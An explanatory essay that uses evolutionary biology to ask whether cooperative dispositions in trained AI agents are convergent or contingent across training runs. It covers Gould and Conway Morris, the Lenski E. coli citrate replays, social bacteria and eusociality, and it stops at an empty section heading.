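# Are cooperative dispositions convergent or contingent across trained AI agents?

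## What convergent and contingent mean, in evolution and in training

Biologists call a trait convergent when it arises repeatedly in independent lineages, within some stated range of conditions. Wings, for example, arose separately in bats, birds, insects and pterosaurs, and the camera eye arose separately in molluscs and vertebrates. They call a trait contingent when its appearance depends on chance events or on an earlier history that could have gone otherwise. The same distinction applies to trained artificial agents. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains an agent from scratch to deal with other agents. Cooperation is a convergent result of that kind of training if it appears every time. If some runs produce cooperators and others produce agents that exploit their partners, the result is contingent on something that varied between the runs.

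### The tape of life

The debate among biologists took its present form from Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), which describes the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia some 530 million years old. Many of its animals have body plans that no living creature shares. Of more than twenty designs of arthropod, the group that includes insects and crabs, only four left descendants. The survivors may have been better built, or they may have been lucky. To find out which, Gould proposed an experiment that he admitted nobody could perform, which was to rewind the tape of life to the Burgess seas, erase everything that followed, and let it run again. If every replay resembles the real history, then that history more or less had to happen. But if survival is a matter of luck, each replay should look different, since there are more than 17 trillion ways to pick ten survivors from a hundred designs.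 Gould thought luck was the better explanation, and doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again.

In his account, every event has causes, so history is not random, and a historian can explain an outcome E afterwards by pointing to the earlier events A, B, C and D. But if B had been slightly different, another outcome would have followed, and it would be just as easy to explain in hindsight. Nobody at A could have predicted which outcome would occur.

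Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist whose work on Cambrian animals had inspired Gould, came to the opposite view. The National Center for Science Education summarizes his 2003 book *Life's Solution* as treating convergence as the hallmark of evolutionary history. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, gives some of the evidence. Flight evolved at least twice, and conceivably four times, among the theropod dinosaurs. Poisonous frogs in Madagascar resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. The motor that turns a microbe's flagellum arose separately in bacteria and in archaea. He argues that few designs work, so "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted in Blount 2017, *American Scientist*). He expects any Earth-like world to evolve shark-like predators, pitcher plants and mushrooms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map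 of life predicts ET so where is he*.

A long list of convergences is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has a list of the times similar conditions failed to produce the same trait. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, note how hard it is to measure how often convergence happens. They also describe how woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, fill the same niche with different anatomy, since woodpeckers get grubs out of dead wood with a beak and the aye-aye uses a finger. The evidence for contingency, Gould's side of the debate, is ambiguous too. A trait may have arisen only once because the first species to have it occupied the niche and kept others from evolving it, in which case a replay of evolution would produce it again. Both sides were arguing from the history of one planet, which is a single run. Biologists have since moved to a narrower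 question, which *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* states as whether anyone can predict the circumstances under which evolution repeats itself.

### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) finds two separate claims in Gould's use of the word. The first, which he calls unpredictability, is that evolution can lead to different outcomes from a single starting point. The second, causal dependence, is that where a lineage ends up depends on where it started. His example of something without causal dependence is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and you can't tell from its position where it started. Whales, by contrast, lack legs for much the same swimming-related reasons as fish, but they still have the remnants of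 a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

Dependence on the starting state and unpredictability can each occur without the other. The outcome of a deterministic process with several possible end states depends on where the process starts and can be predicted perfectly from there. If a process ends in one of two states with even odds wherever it starts, its outcome is unpredictable but doesn't depend on the start. Beatty also describes a version of contingency that combines the two, common among philosophers of history, in which the earlier states are necessary but not sufficient for the outcome.

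Gould blurred the distinction by describing the replay in two ways. In some passages the tape restarts from an identical point, and in others someone first alters a small early event. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* argues for the identical restart. Chance then produces the first small difference, whereas altering the start by hand leaves the origin of that difference unexplained. Blount and colleagues think Gould leaned towards the altered version in the same book. The two versions are different experiments that can give different answers, which matters more to an experimenter than the scholarly dispute.

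Eric Desjardins, another philosopher, distinguishes dependence on initial conditions from path dependence. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, explains the distinction with examples. The probability that someone exposed to radiation at Chernobyl will die of it depends largely on the dose, which is an initial condition. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also change the probabilities. For example, the same mutations in a different order may fail to produce the same trait. Cyr Desjardins, in *Historicity in biology*, attributes this to the capacity of a process to retain information from its past. Blount and colleagues conclude that Gould's two notions are aspects of the same thing, since a path-dependent system is sensitive both to its starting point and to later accidents. That seems right about evolution, but it still helps to separate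 the two notions when interpreting an experiment, because a test that varies only chance cannot detect dependence on the starting point.

### One peak or several

Whether accidents have lasting effects depends on how the possible outcomes are arranged. Biologists picture this arrangement as an adaptive landscape, a map on which genotypes that differ by few mutations lie close together and height represents fitness in a given environment. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill, while mutation and random drift scatter it. If the landscape is smooth and has one peak, selection eventually brings every population to the top. If there are several peaks, a population can get stuck on a low one because every small step from there leads down.

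An invented example with two genes shows how one fitness landscape can produce both of Beatty's meanings of contingency. Each gene has two versions, which makes four genotypes: *ab* with fitness 1.0, *Ab* and *aB* with 0.9, and *AB* with 1.2. A population changes one gene at a time and moves only to fitter genotypes. If it starts at *ab*, it stays there even though *AB* is fitter, and if it starts at *AB*, it also stays there, so the outcome depends on the starting point, which is causal dependence. If it starts at *Ab*, it can move to either *ab* or *AB*, depending on which mutation happens first, which is unpredictability. If the fitness of *ab* were 0.8 instead, *AB* would be the only peak and all four starting points would lead to it, so neither chance nor history would affect the outcome.

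An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process leads to that outcome. In the smooth version of the example, the basin of *AB* is the entire map.

Blount and colleagues call the landscape an imperfect metaphor. Real genotypes vary in far too many dimensions to draw, and a change of environment can turn hills into valleys. For social behaviour, the landscape also changes whenever the partners change, because how well a strategy does depends on what they do.

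### The prisoner's dilemma and the agents that learn to play it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The standard small model of one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment P each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs are as follows, the first player's first:

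| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing alone. When the game repeats, experimenters usually also require that two rewards for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the payoffs to a defector and the cooperator it exploits (2R > T + S), so that players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Repetition lets players respond to past moves, and learning can then settle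 in more than one equilibrium.

Many of the agents that play such games learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions with high reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a neural network, the policy is stored in the weights, a large set of adjustable numbers.

A training run is one complete training of an agent or a group of agents. Chance affects several parts of a run, such as the initial weights and which actions the agent tries. A computer generates all this randomness from one number, the random seed, so changing the seed changes the random values. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

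### Why one game cannot reveal a disposition

A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to cooperate across partners and situations. A cooperative move is weak evidence of one, because players with different strategies can make the same move. For example, suppose one player in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, another cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, and a third cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when the partner can no longer respond. If each plays with a partner that always cooperates, all three cooperate for the first nine rounds. An observer would need to see the first two play with a partner that defects to tell them apart, and would need to see the last round to identify the third.

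Other explanations have nothing to do with the partner. An agent might favour whichever option comes first on the list, or a language model might recognise the game and repeat a textbook answer. Changing the game's payoffs, wording and length helps rule these out. In self-play, an agent only meets partners that share its habits, so it may stop cooperating with an unfamiliar one.

Playing more games with one agent also doesn't reveal much about training. Ten thousand games describe that agent very exactly, but they come from one training run, and a claim about what training tends to produce needs many. If a share *q* of all seeds would yield a defector, the probability of meeting none in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent level, five cooperative runs out of five are compatible with a *q* as high as 45 per cent, and twenty out of twenty with a *q* as high as about 14 per cent.

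### Convergent across what?

Biologists rerun evolution in the laboratory using experimental designs that carry over fairly directly to training. Blount and colleagues describe two of them. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions. In a historical difference experiment, populations first acquire different histories and then evolve under the same conditions.

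| In evolution | In training | What different outcomes would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same ancestor, same environment | Same starting model and task, new seed | Unpredictability |
| Different ancestors, same environment | Different starting models, same task | Causal dependence on history |
| Same ancestor, different environments | Same starting model, new task or partners | Dependence on the environment |

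Changing the random seed replays more of the training process in some experiments than in others. When an agent starts from random weights, the seed changes both those weights and the chance events during training. When a developer further trains a finished language model, every run starts from the same weights, and the seed changes only things like the order of the examples and the sampled actions. These runs can agree simply because they inherit so much from the same model. *Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* makes a related point about biology. Gould's position requires contingency from particular kinds of process, and it is not enough that things could have gone differently. With trained agents, too, it matters whether differences between runs come from initial weights, exploration or the choice of partners.

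Gould's altered restart is also easy to do in training, because a developer can save a model halfway through a run, copy it, change one thing in the copy and let both continue.

Agreement across seeds settles only the first row of the table. Twenty agents might train on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and all learn to defect, while twenty others train in a long repeated game against partners who retaliate and all learn to cooperate. Both results are convergent across seeds, but whether the agents cooperate depends entirely on the environment. Someone who saw only the second group might mistake cooperation for a general product of learning.

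Small lizards called anoles have repeatedly evolved similar forms, but only for certain traits in certain places. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, they include short-legged species that live on twigs and long-legged species that live on tree trunks and the ground. Jonathan Losos and colleagues showed in 1998, as Blount recounts, that lizards of one type on different islands are almost never close relatives, so the types must have evolved separately on each island. But *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that many mainland anoles do not fit the island types, and that anole skulls converge in a different pattern from limbs.

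Ancestry limits convergence in the same way. Conway Morris remarks that it is hardly surprising that bird-like animals evolved several times among theropods, which already walked on two legs and had the beginnings of feathers. This raises the question of how probable theropods were, and he answers that an older group of reptiles independently evolved theropod-like forms. The same question applies to each earlier ancestor. Blount and colleagues find that repeated evolution is common among close relatives and becomes less likely as lineages diverge, which is a reason to be careful about extending a result from one family of models to another.

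The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the trait. Gould conceded this, calling the dispute a question "of scale, or level of focus". He thought the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable and expected mobile animals to have matching left and right sides, but he considered vertebrates, primates and humans contingent. Conway Morris used a broader description to defend convergence. When one of twelve laboratory populations of *E. coli* evolved a new way to feed on citrate, he granted that this was an accident but called it parochial, since most other microbes can use citrate. Narrow descriptions can also support convergence. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) surveyed known genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts and found that similar traits have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes.

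A simulation suggests that lineages with the same function are more likely to share a mechanism when selection acts on many traits. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (Jiang, Pennell and Sallan, 2026) models lineages in which 50 regulatory genes jointly produce a set of traits. The vector X is the activity of the genes, the matrix C is their effects on the traits, and the vector z is the ideal traits. A lineage is perfectly adapted when CX = z. If selection acts on only a few traits, there are few equations for 50 unknowns, so infinitely many settings of the genes will work and lineages can perform the same function by different means. As the number of traits approaches 50, the solutions narrow towards one, and even lineages with different ancestors end up with similar gene activity. Among lineages with a common ancestor, however, differences in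 gene activity first grew with the number of traits and shrank only later. Convergence was also weaker when C could evolve.

The model is deliberately minimal and concerns genes, so it can only suggest that fewer policies score equally well when agents train with a wide range of partners and tasks than when they train on one game with one partner. Twenty agents trained on the same game might all cooperate in it but respond differently the first time a partner defects. Cooperating with the training partner would then be a convergent trait, and forgiving a single defection would be a contingent one.

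### Where the analogy breaks down

Evolution works by differential reproduction. Mutation produces new variants in a population without regard to their usefulness, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Some methods of training neural networks also keep a population of agents and copy the successful ones, but most do not. Instead, an algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the reward, and moves the weights that way. Noise in these estimates acts loosely like mutation and drift, but there is no reason to expect it to make outcomes vary in the same proportions. The fraction of bacterial populations that diverge in an experiment therefore does not predict the fraction of training runs that will. Researchers can still borrow the design of the evolution experiments and the practice of counting independent runs.

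Nature also has no counterpart to the developer, who chooses the reward and can change it after seeing an outcome they dislike. If a company discards every run that produces an exploitative agent and releases a cooperative one, the public sees only that agent, and its cooperation may be due more to the company's choice among runs than to the training.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some also learn from the output of other models. The shared text contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including advice on how to play it. When models from five companies cooperate in a game, they may have inherited that behavior from a common source rather than developed it independently, so they may amount to far fewer than five independent observations. Biologists resolve this ambiguity with a family tree, as Losos and colleagues did for the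 anoles. Nobody outside the companies can draw such a tree for language models with confidence, because developers seldom disclose their training data in full.

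## Replay experiments with bacteria

Microbiologists now routinely replay the tape of life on a small scale, which Gould thought nobody could do. They use bacteria, which divide several times a day, survive freezing and can number in the hundreds of millions in a small flask. Richard Lenski, an American microbiologist, began the longest of these experiments in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single cell. By 2018, when Blount and colleagues reviewed the results, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

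These bacteria compete for sugar, and the experiment was not designed to present them with a social dilemma. It is relevant because its twelve populations look convergent on some measures and contingent on others, and because biologists later used similar methods on bacteria that do cooperate.

### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers move 1 per cent of each population into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium every day, where the cells multiply until the glucose runs out. The populations grow back a hundredfold each day, which takes about 6.64 doublings, or generations. At the start of the experiment, each population peaked at around 500 million cells. The populations never mix. The founding strain doesn't exchange genes and carries no plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another,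 so all new variation has to come from mutation.

Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Unlike fossils, the frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can measure fitness by putting evolved bacteria in a flask with their own ancestors and seeing which grow faster. They can also thaw a sample and let evolution continue from that point again.

The twelve populations gained fitness in parallel. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection*, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed by only a few per cent. In all twelve, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. All twelve also evolved larger cells, grew faster on glucose, and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose through similar deletions of DNA. At least three genes each acquired mutations in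 all twelve populations. Most genes had no mutations in any population, so chance is a poor explanation for the overlap.

But even when the same gene changed in several populations, the mutations were rarely identical. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. The populations differed more in environments they had not evolved in. Blount reports that after 2,000 generations on glucose, their changes in fitness varied a hundred times more on maltose and lactose, two other sugars, than on glucose. Tests on glucose alone would have missed nearly all of this variation.

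One population split into two types before generation 6,000, and both have persisted. The L type grows faster on glucose but dies more often once the glucose is gone. The S type survives better without glucose, partly by scavenging from burst L cells. Each type does better when it is rare, so neither drives out the other. The S type seems to depend on a loss of activity in one regulatory gene, which researchers have not seen in the other populations. That loss probably helped only because L cells had already evolved to grow quickly and die sooner. Several other populations also contain coexisting lineages, though it's not clear whether they coexist for the same reasons.

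### Repeatability falls from fitness to traits to genes

Blount and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria, yeasts and algae. Parallel replays were used in 35 studies, historical difference experiments in 14, and evolution restarted from stored samples in five, with some studies using more than one design. Replicate populations usually changed in the same general direction. They were most alike in fitness, less alike in the traits behind it (their phenotypes), and least alike in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar contrast in viruses, whose evolutionary history affected their genes but not their phenotypes.

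The order makes sense if many genotypes can produce the same trait and several combinations of traits can produce the same fitness, because selection acts on fitness however an organism achieves it. There are exceptions. In a few experiments, the same genes changed in every population and the traits still differed. Some replicates also diverged sharply. In one experiment, five populations of algae at raised carbon dioxide levels evolved two very different responses. The reviewers chose the 51 studies for variety, not at random, so the studies are better evidence for the order than for any particular rate of repetition.

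For trained agents, reward corresponds roughly to fitness, behaviour to phenotype, and weights to genes. A cooperative disposition belongs with behaviour, so based on the bacterial evidence, it may differ between agents even when their reward curves match.

### The flask that turned cloudy

On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper was doing the daily transfer when he noticed that one population was much cloudier than the other eleven. Cloudiness means more cells, and every earlier case had been contamination, so the laboratory threw the population out and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and at its peak it was about ten times cloudier than the rest. The cells carried mutations found only in that population, so they could not have been contaminants.

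The bacteria were eating citrate, which the medium had always contained at twelve times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but normally can't import it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long used this inability to identify the species. The bacterium has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that imports citrate, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In one lineage, a DNA duplication placed a copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that is on in those conditions, which gave the cells a weak ability to use citrate by about generation 31,500. Extra copies of the new arrangement strengthened the ability, and the population grew several-fold shortly after generation 33,000.

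None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate by generation 65,000, despite its enormous benefit. Blount considered two explanations. The trait might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might also need earlier mutations that only this population happened to have accumulated. Restarting evolution from frozen samples can distinguish between the two. If the mutation is merely rare, old and recent samples should produce citrate users equally often, but if earlier mutations matter, samples frozen after those mutations appeared should produce them more often.

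Blount and his colleagues restarted the population with cells from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. They report that citrate use evolved again only in populations founded by cells from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Something before generation 20,000 had raised the odds of evolving citrate use, although they remained very low. By then the population had divided into three lineages, and some cells in each were capable of evolving the trait. To Blount, this suggests that more than one preparatory mutation was involved.

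*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that the trait's effect on fitness also changed during the experiment. In the ancestor, using citrate would have been slightly beneficial, but bacteria with mutations that improved growth on glucose would have outcompeted any citrate user. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of them apparently adaptations to feeding on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly beneficial again. By then big improvements on glucose had become scarce, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. The trait therefore needed a suitable genetic background and weaker competition at the same time.

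Restarting from stored samples has revealed this kind of dependence in other cases too. In another of the twelve populations, one early lineage died out even though it was fitter than its rival. When Robert Woods and colleagues replayed the competition, the rival won again because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. A developer who compares two training runs early and keeps the one with the higher reward could in principle make the wrong choice for the same reason.

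### The objection from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, think the trait seemed rare only because of how Lenski's laboratory ran the experiment. The microbiologist Barry Hall had obtained a citrate-using *E. coli* in about two weeks in 1982, and Van Hofwegen's team wanted to know why Lenski's took 15 years. They grew bacteria either with citrate as the only food or with a little glucose or glycerol as well. In the second setup they transferred the cells once a week instead of once a day, so the bacteria spent days with only citrate left to eat. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. They sequenced four mutants and found the same type of DNA changes as in Lenski's population.

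Their explanation begins with the usual first step, which is to make extra copies of *citT*. Such duplications are common, but they slow the cell's growth and are easily lost. With daily transfers, a cell with extra copies has only a few hours to benefit before fresh glucose arrives and faster-growing cells overtake it, whereas weekly transfers give it days.

They also point to the strain. Most of their mutants came from strain K-12, whereas Lenski had used a variety of strain B. A cell that imports citrate exports succinate, which is also food, so it benefits fully only if it can take the succinate back in. K-12 can do this, but Lenski's strain has a small deletion that prevents it and needs an additional mutation to compensate. The results differed accordingly. In the comparison that used the lower citrate concentration of Lenski's medium, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 yielded citrate users within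 nine weeks, but only 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain did. The experimenters did not continue the Lenski-strain flasks long enough to obtain strong growth.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate the case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* and estimate that a cell of Lenski's strain has about a one in 10¹⁴ chance of acquiring both necessary changes. The experiment had grown roughly 10¹⁴ cells by generation 33,000, so on this view the trait appeared about when expected and needed no special history. They write that if Lenski had chosen K-12, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly.

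The experiments show that the trait evolves easily under some conditions, but they do less to weaken the claim that it depended on history under Lenski's conditions. If the chance per cell had always been one in 10¹⁴, 8.4 trillion ancestral cells should have produced about 0.08 mutants, so finding none is consistent with both a constant chance and dependence on history. But late samples evolved the trait more often than early ones, which a constant chance does not explain.

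The estimate also leaves plenty of room for luck. If the expected number of successes across the whole experiment is one, the probability of getting none is about 37 per cent, so a repeat of all twelve flasks could easily have produced no citrate user. This unpredictability is one sense of contingency. The point about K-12 illustrates the other sense, causal dependence, because it means that a small deletion in the founding strain changed the outcome for decades.

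The important difference in Van Hofwegen and colleagues' experiment was the environment. Their result belongs in the third row of the table in the previous section, and Lenski's in the first two. Citrate use is therefore close to convergent in K-12 under prolonged starvation, and contingent in Lenski's strain under daily feeding. Similarly, a behaviour that appears in one of twelve training runs may appear in nearly all of them after a schedule change that seems minor to the person making it.

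### Adaptation, chance and history

Counting the populations that evolved a trait works when the trait is either present or absent. Some traits, such as fitness or a rate of cooperation, vary by degree. In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to measure three contributions to such traits separately. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose.

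Populations founded by the same clone share a past, so any differences among them must have arisen by chance during the new phase. Populations founded by different clones also have different pasts, so any variation among them beyond what chance can explain is due to history. Adaptation is the change in the average across all populations from start to finish.

An invented example with three founding clones illustrates the calculation. Fitness is relative to a standard strain, and cell size is in arbitrary units.

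| Founder | Fitness at start | Fitness of three replicates at end | Size at start | Size of three replicates at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.19, 1.21, 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 2.0 | 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 |

Average fitness rises from 0.80 to 1.21, so adaptation contributes 0.41. Chance contributes the variance within each trio, which is 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). The averages of the three trios are 1.20, 1.21 and 1.22, with a variance of 0.0001. Chance alone would give these averages a variance of about 0.00013 (0.0004 ÷ 3). The observed variance is no larger than that, so the estimated contribution of history is zero, even though the founders began far apart.

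Cell size, unlike fitness, depends more on history than on adaptation or chance. Its average rises only from 1.5 to 1.7, so adaptation contributes 0.2. The variance within each trio is 0.04, so chance has a standard deviation of 0.2. The trio averages are 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, with a variance of 0.16. Subtracting the 0.013 that chance would produce leaves about 0.147, so history has a standard deviation of 0.38. Knowing a population's founder would therefore help predict its cell size fairly well but would be no help in predicting its fitness.

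The real experiment had a similar outcome. The clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose but converged rapidly. Travisano and colleagues found that history and chance had a stronger influence on cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness. This is probably their most useful finding for studying training. Selection removes the effects of history from traits it acts on strongly, but those effects remain in other traits. Agents with different starting points should therefore end up alike if cooperating has a large effect on reward, and still reflect those starting points if it has little effect.

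The design transfers directly to trained agents if researchers train each of several starting models with several seeds. If they trained each model only once, they could not separate the effects of history from those of chance.

Later experiments of this type suggest that convergence has limits. In a study of 230 yeast strains, further adaptation tended to erase their initial differences. But two closely related genotypes of the virus φ6 differed in how much they could still improve, and *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to the laboratory at different rates that their initial fitness did not explain. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and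 colleagues distinguish old ancestry from recent adaptation. They find that both affect fitness, but only recent history does so in a predictable pattern.

### Bacteria that cooperate

In the experiments so far, the environment was mostly a flask of sugar. When other organisms are a large part of the environment, their evolution also affects the outcome. Justin Meyer and colleagues showed this with a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus could evolve to enter the cell through a different molecule on its surface, but replays showed that whether it did depended on which mutations the bacteria had already evolved.

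The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* faces a social dilemma much like the one in the previous section. Its cells move across surfaces in groups and hunt other microbes together. When they starve, many thousands gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some become hardy spores and many others die. A cell that takes more than its share of the places among the spores gains at the others' expense, but if every cell did so, no fruiting body would form.

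Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Lenski tested what happens to these social behaviours when they are of no use. In *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution in an unstructured habitat* (1998), they grew twelve populations for 1,000 generations in shaken liquid, where cells were too sparse and too disturbed to interact. The populations became better at growing in liquid, and most also declined significantly in all the main social behaviours, including moving in groups, building fruiting bodies and forming spores, so the loss was largely convergent. They infer that maintaining these behaviours was a disadvantage in an environment where they had no use, which means selection probably favoured losing them.

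A bacterium that has stopped cooperating may or may not exploit those that still do. To test this, the same three researchers mixed some of the evolved strains with their cooperative ancestor and starved them, in *Developmental cheating in the social bacterium Myxococcus xanthus* (2000). Clones from several lines cheated, meaning that they made up a larger share of the spores than of the original mixture. Cheating had not been rewarded in the liquid, where there was no cooperation to exploit. The ability was a by-product of losing cooperation, and it showed up only when a cooperator was present. Testing each strain on its own would have shown only that it failed to build fruiting bodies.

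Cooperation can also return after its usual mechanism is lost. In *Evolution of novel cooperative swarming in the bacterium Myxococcus xanthus* (2003), Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu worked with bacteria that could not make pili, the hair-like filaments that cells need to swarm across soft surfaces. On a soft surface, where spreading gives access to fresh food, evolving lines regained the ability to swarm by producing more of a sticky material that binds cells together. Making this material puts each cell at a disadvantage but lets the group expand much faster. Group movement is thus repeatable in this environment even though its mechanism isn't, as one would expect if traits are more repeatable than genes.

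Together with the liquid experiment, this result suggests that the environment has considerable influence on whether a species cooperates. The species lost cooperation where interaction was impossible and regained it where spreading together was advantageous. But neither environment contained an exploitative partner.

In *Experimental evolution of selfish policing in social bacteria* (2011), Pauline Manhes and Velicer let a cooperative strain evolve through repeated rounds of starvation, each time mixing it with a cheater that they did not allow to evolve. The evolving populations became much more successful in the cheater's presence, but in different ways. Some evolved to suppress the cheater, a form of policing, while others evolved new ways to gain at the expense of their partners. Policing raised the output of mixed groups, but Manhes and Velicer call it selfish because it spread by benefiting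 the bacteria that did it.

Of these results, this split is the closest to the question about trained agents. The lines had the same ancestor, opponent and schedule, yet exploitation by a partner led to more than one kind of social behaviour. Measuring only the lines' success in the cheater's presence would not have distinguished policing from exploitation.

### Insect societies

Eusociality, the way of life of ants, honeybees and many wasps, is the most elaborate form of cooperation to have evolved repeatedly outside the laboratory. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers, 2025) defines it by three features: individuals care for young together, some reproduce while others mostly work, and generations overlap. Eusociality is puzzling because workers give up having offspring to help raise their mother's.

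A leading answer is the monogamy hypothesis, which holds that eusociality could begin only where females mated with one male for life. It relies on Hamilton's rule, which states that a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to relatives, weighted by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's own reproductive loss. A female is related to her offspring by 1/2. If her mother mated with only one male, she is also related to her siblings by 1/2 on average, provided there are as many brothers as sisters. (In ants, bees and wasps, which have an unusual system of inheritance, this is the average of 3/4 for sisters and 1/4 for brothers.) Raising a sibling is then worth exactly as much as raising an offspring, so any small advantage of working in a group favours helping.

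If the mother mated equally with *n* males, the average relatedness to siblings falls to 1/4 + 1/(4*n*). With two males it is 3/8, so a helper has to raise four siblings for every three offspring she gives up to break even. With many males, the ratio approaches two siblings per offspring.

Comparisons across species fit the hypothesis. William Hughes and colleagues, in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008), compared mating habits across 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. They inferred that females mated with only one male in the ancestors of all eight independent eusocial lineages they examined. Queens of honeybees and some other species now mate with many males, but this evolved after workers had largely lost the ability to breed alone.

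The strength of the eight-out-of-eight result as evidence depends on how common single mating was among the solitary species that never became eusocial. If 90 per cent of those species also mated once, eight monogamous ancestors in a row would turn up 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸) even if monogamy had no effect. *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (2011), by Peter Nonacs, a biologist who has modelled the problem, argues that cooperation does not evolve more readily just because mothers mate once. Others have proposed routes that don't always need strict monogamy, for example that mothers manipulate their daughters into helping, or that daughters stay because they may inherit the nest.

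Di Pietro and colleagues tested part of the argument with the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. Early in the season, they removed about a quarter of the young workers from some nests, about half from others and none from the rest, to imitate a population in which only some daughters stay to help. Twelve of the twenty nests survived to produce males and future queens. The number of these offspring rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters that stayed, because early workers raise more workers, who then raise more young.

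An earlier model had suggested that such increasing returns would favour helping when females mate with several males, because a brood is then more likely to have at least one father who carries a rare gene for helping. When Di Pietro and colleagues put their measurements into a genetic model, the gene spread more easily under single mating, and could spread under multiple mating only if productivity was unrealistically high. Under single mating, it could spread even when a helper was no better at raising young than a solitary female. This supports the monogamy hypothesis, but the estimates come from twelve nests of a species whose ancestors have been eusocial for some 50 million years.

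None of this makes eusociality likely, even for insects that already live together. Carpenter bees and their relatives (the subfamily Xylocopinae) are a good test because they have had so long to evolve it. Sandra Rehan, Remko Leys and Michael Schwarz reconstructed the group's family tree in *A mid-Cretaceous origin of sociality in xylocopine bees with only two origins of true worker castes indicates severe barriers to eusociality* (2012). They concluded that the common ancestor already lived in very small colonies without a worker caste. Since then, true workers, committed for life to not reproducing, have evolved only twice, and at least four lineages have gone back to nesting alone. They think true workers are rare because they evolve only in unusual ecological circumstances, since lack of time can hardly explain the rarity.

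## Simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

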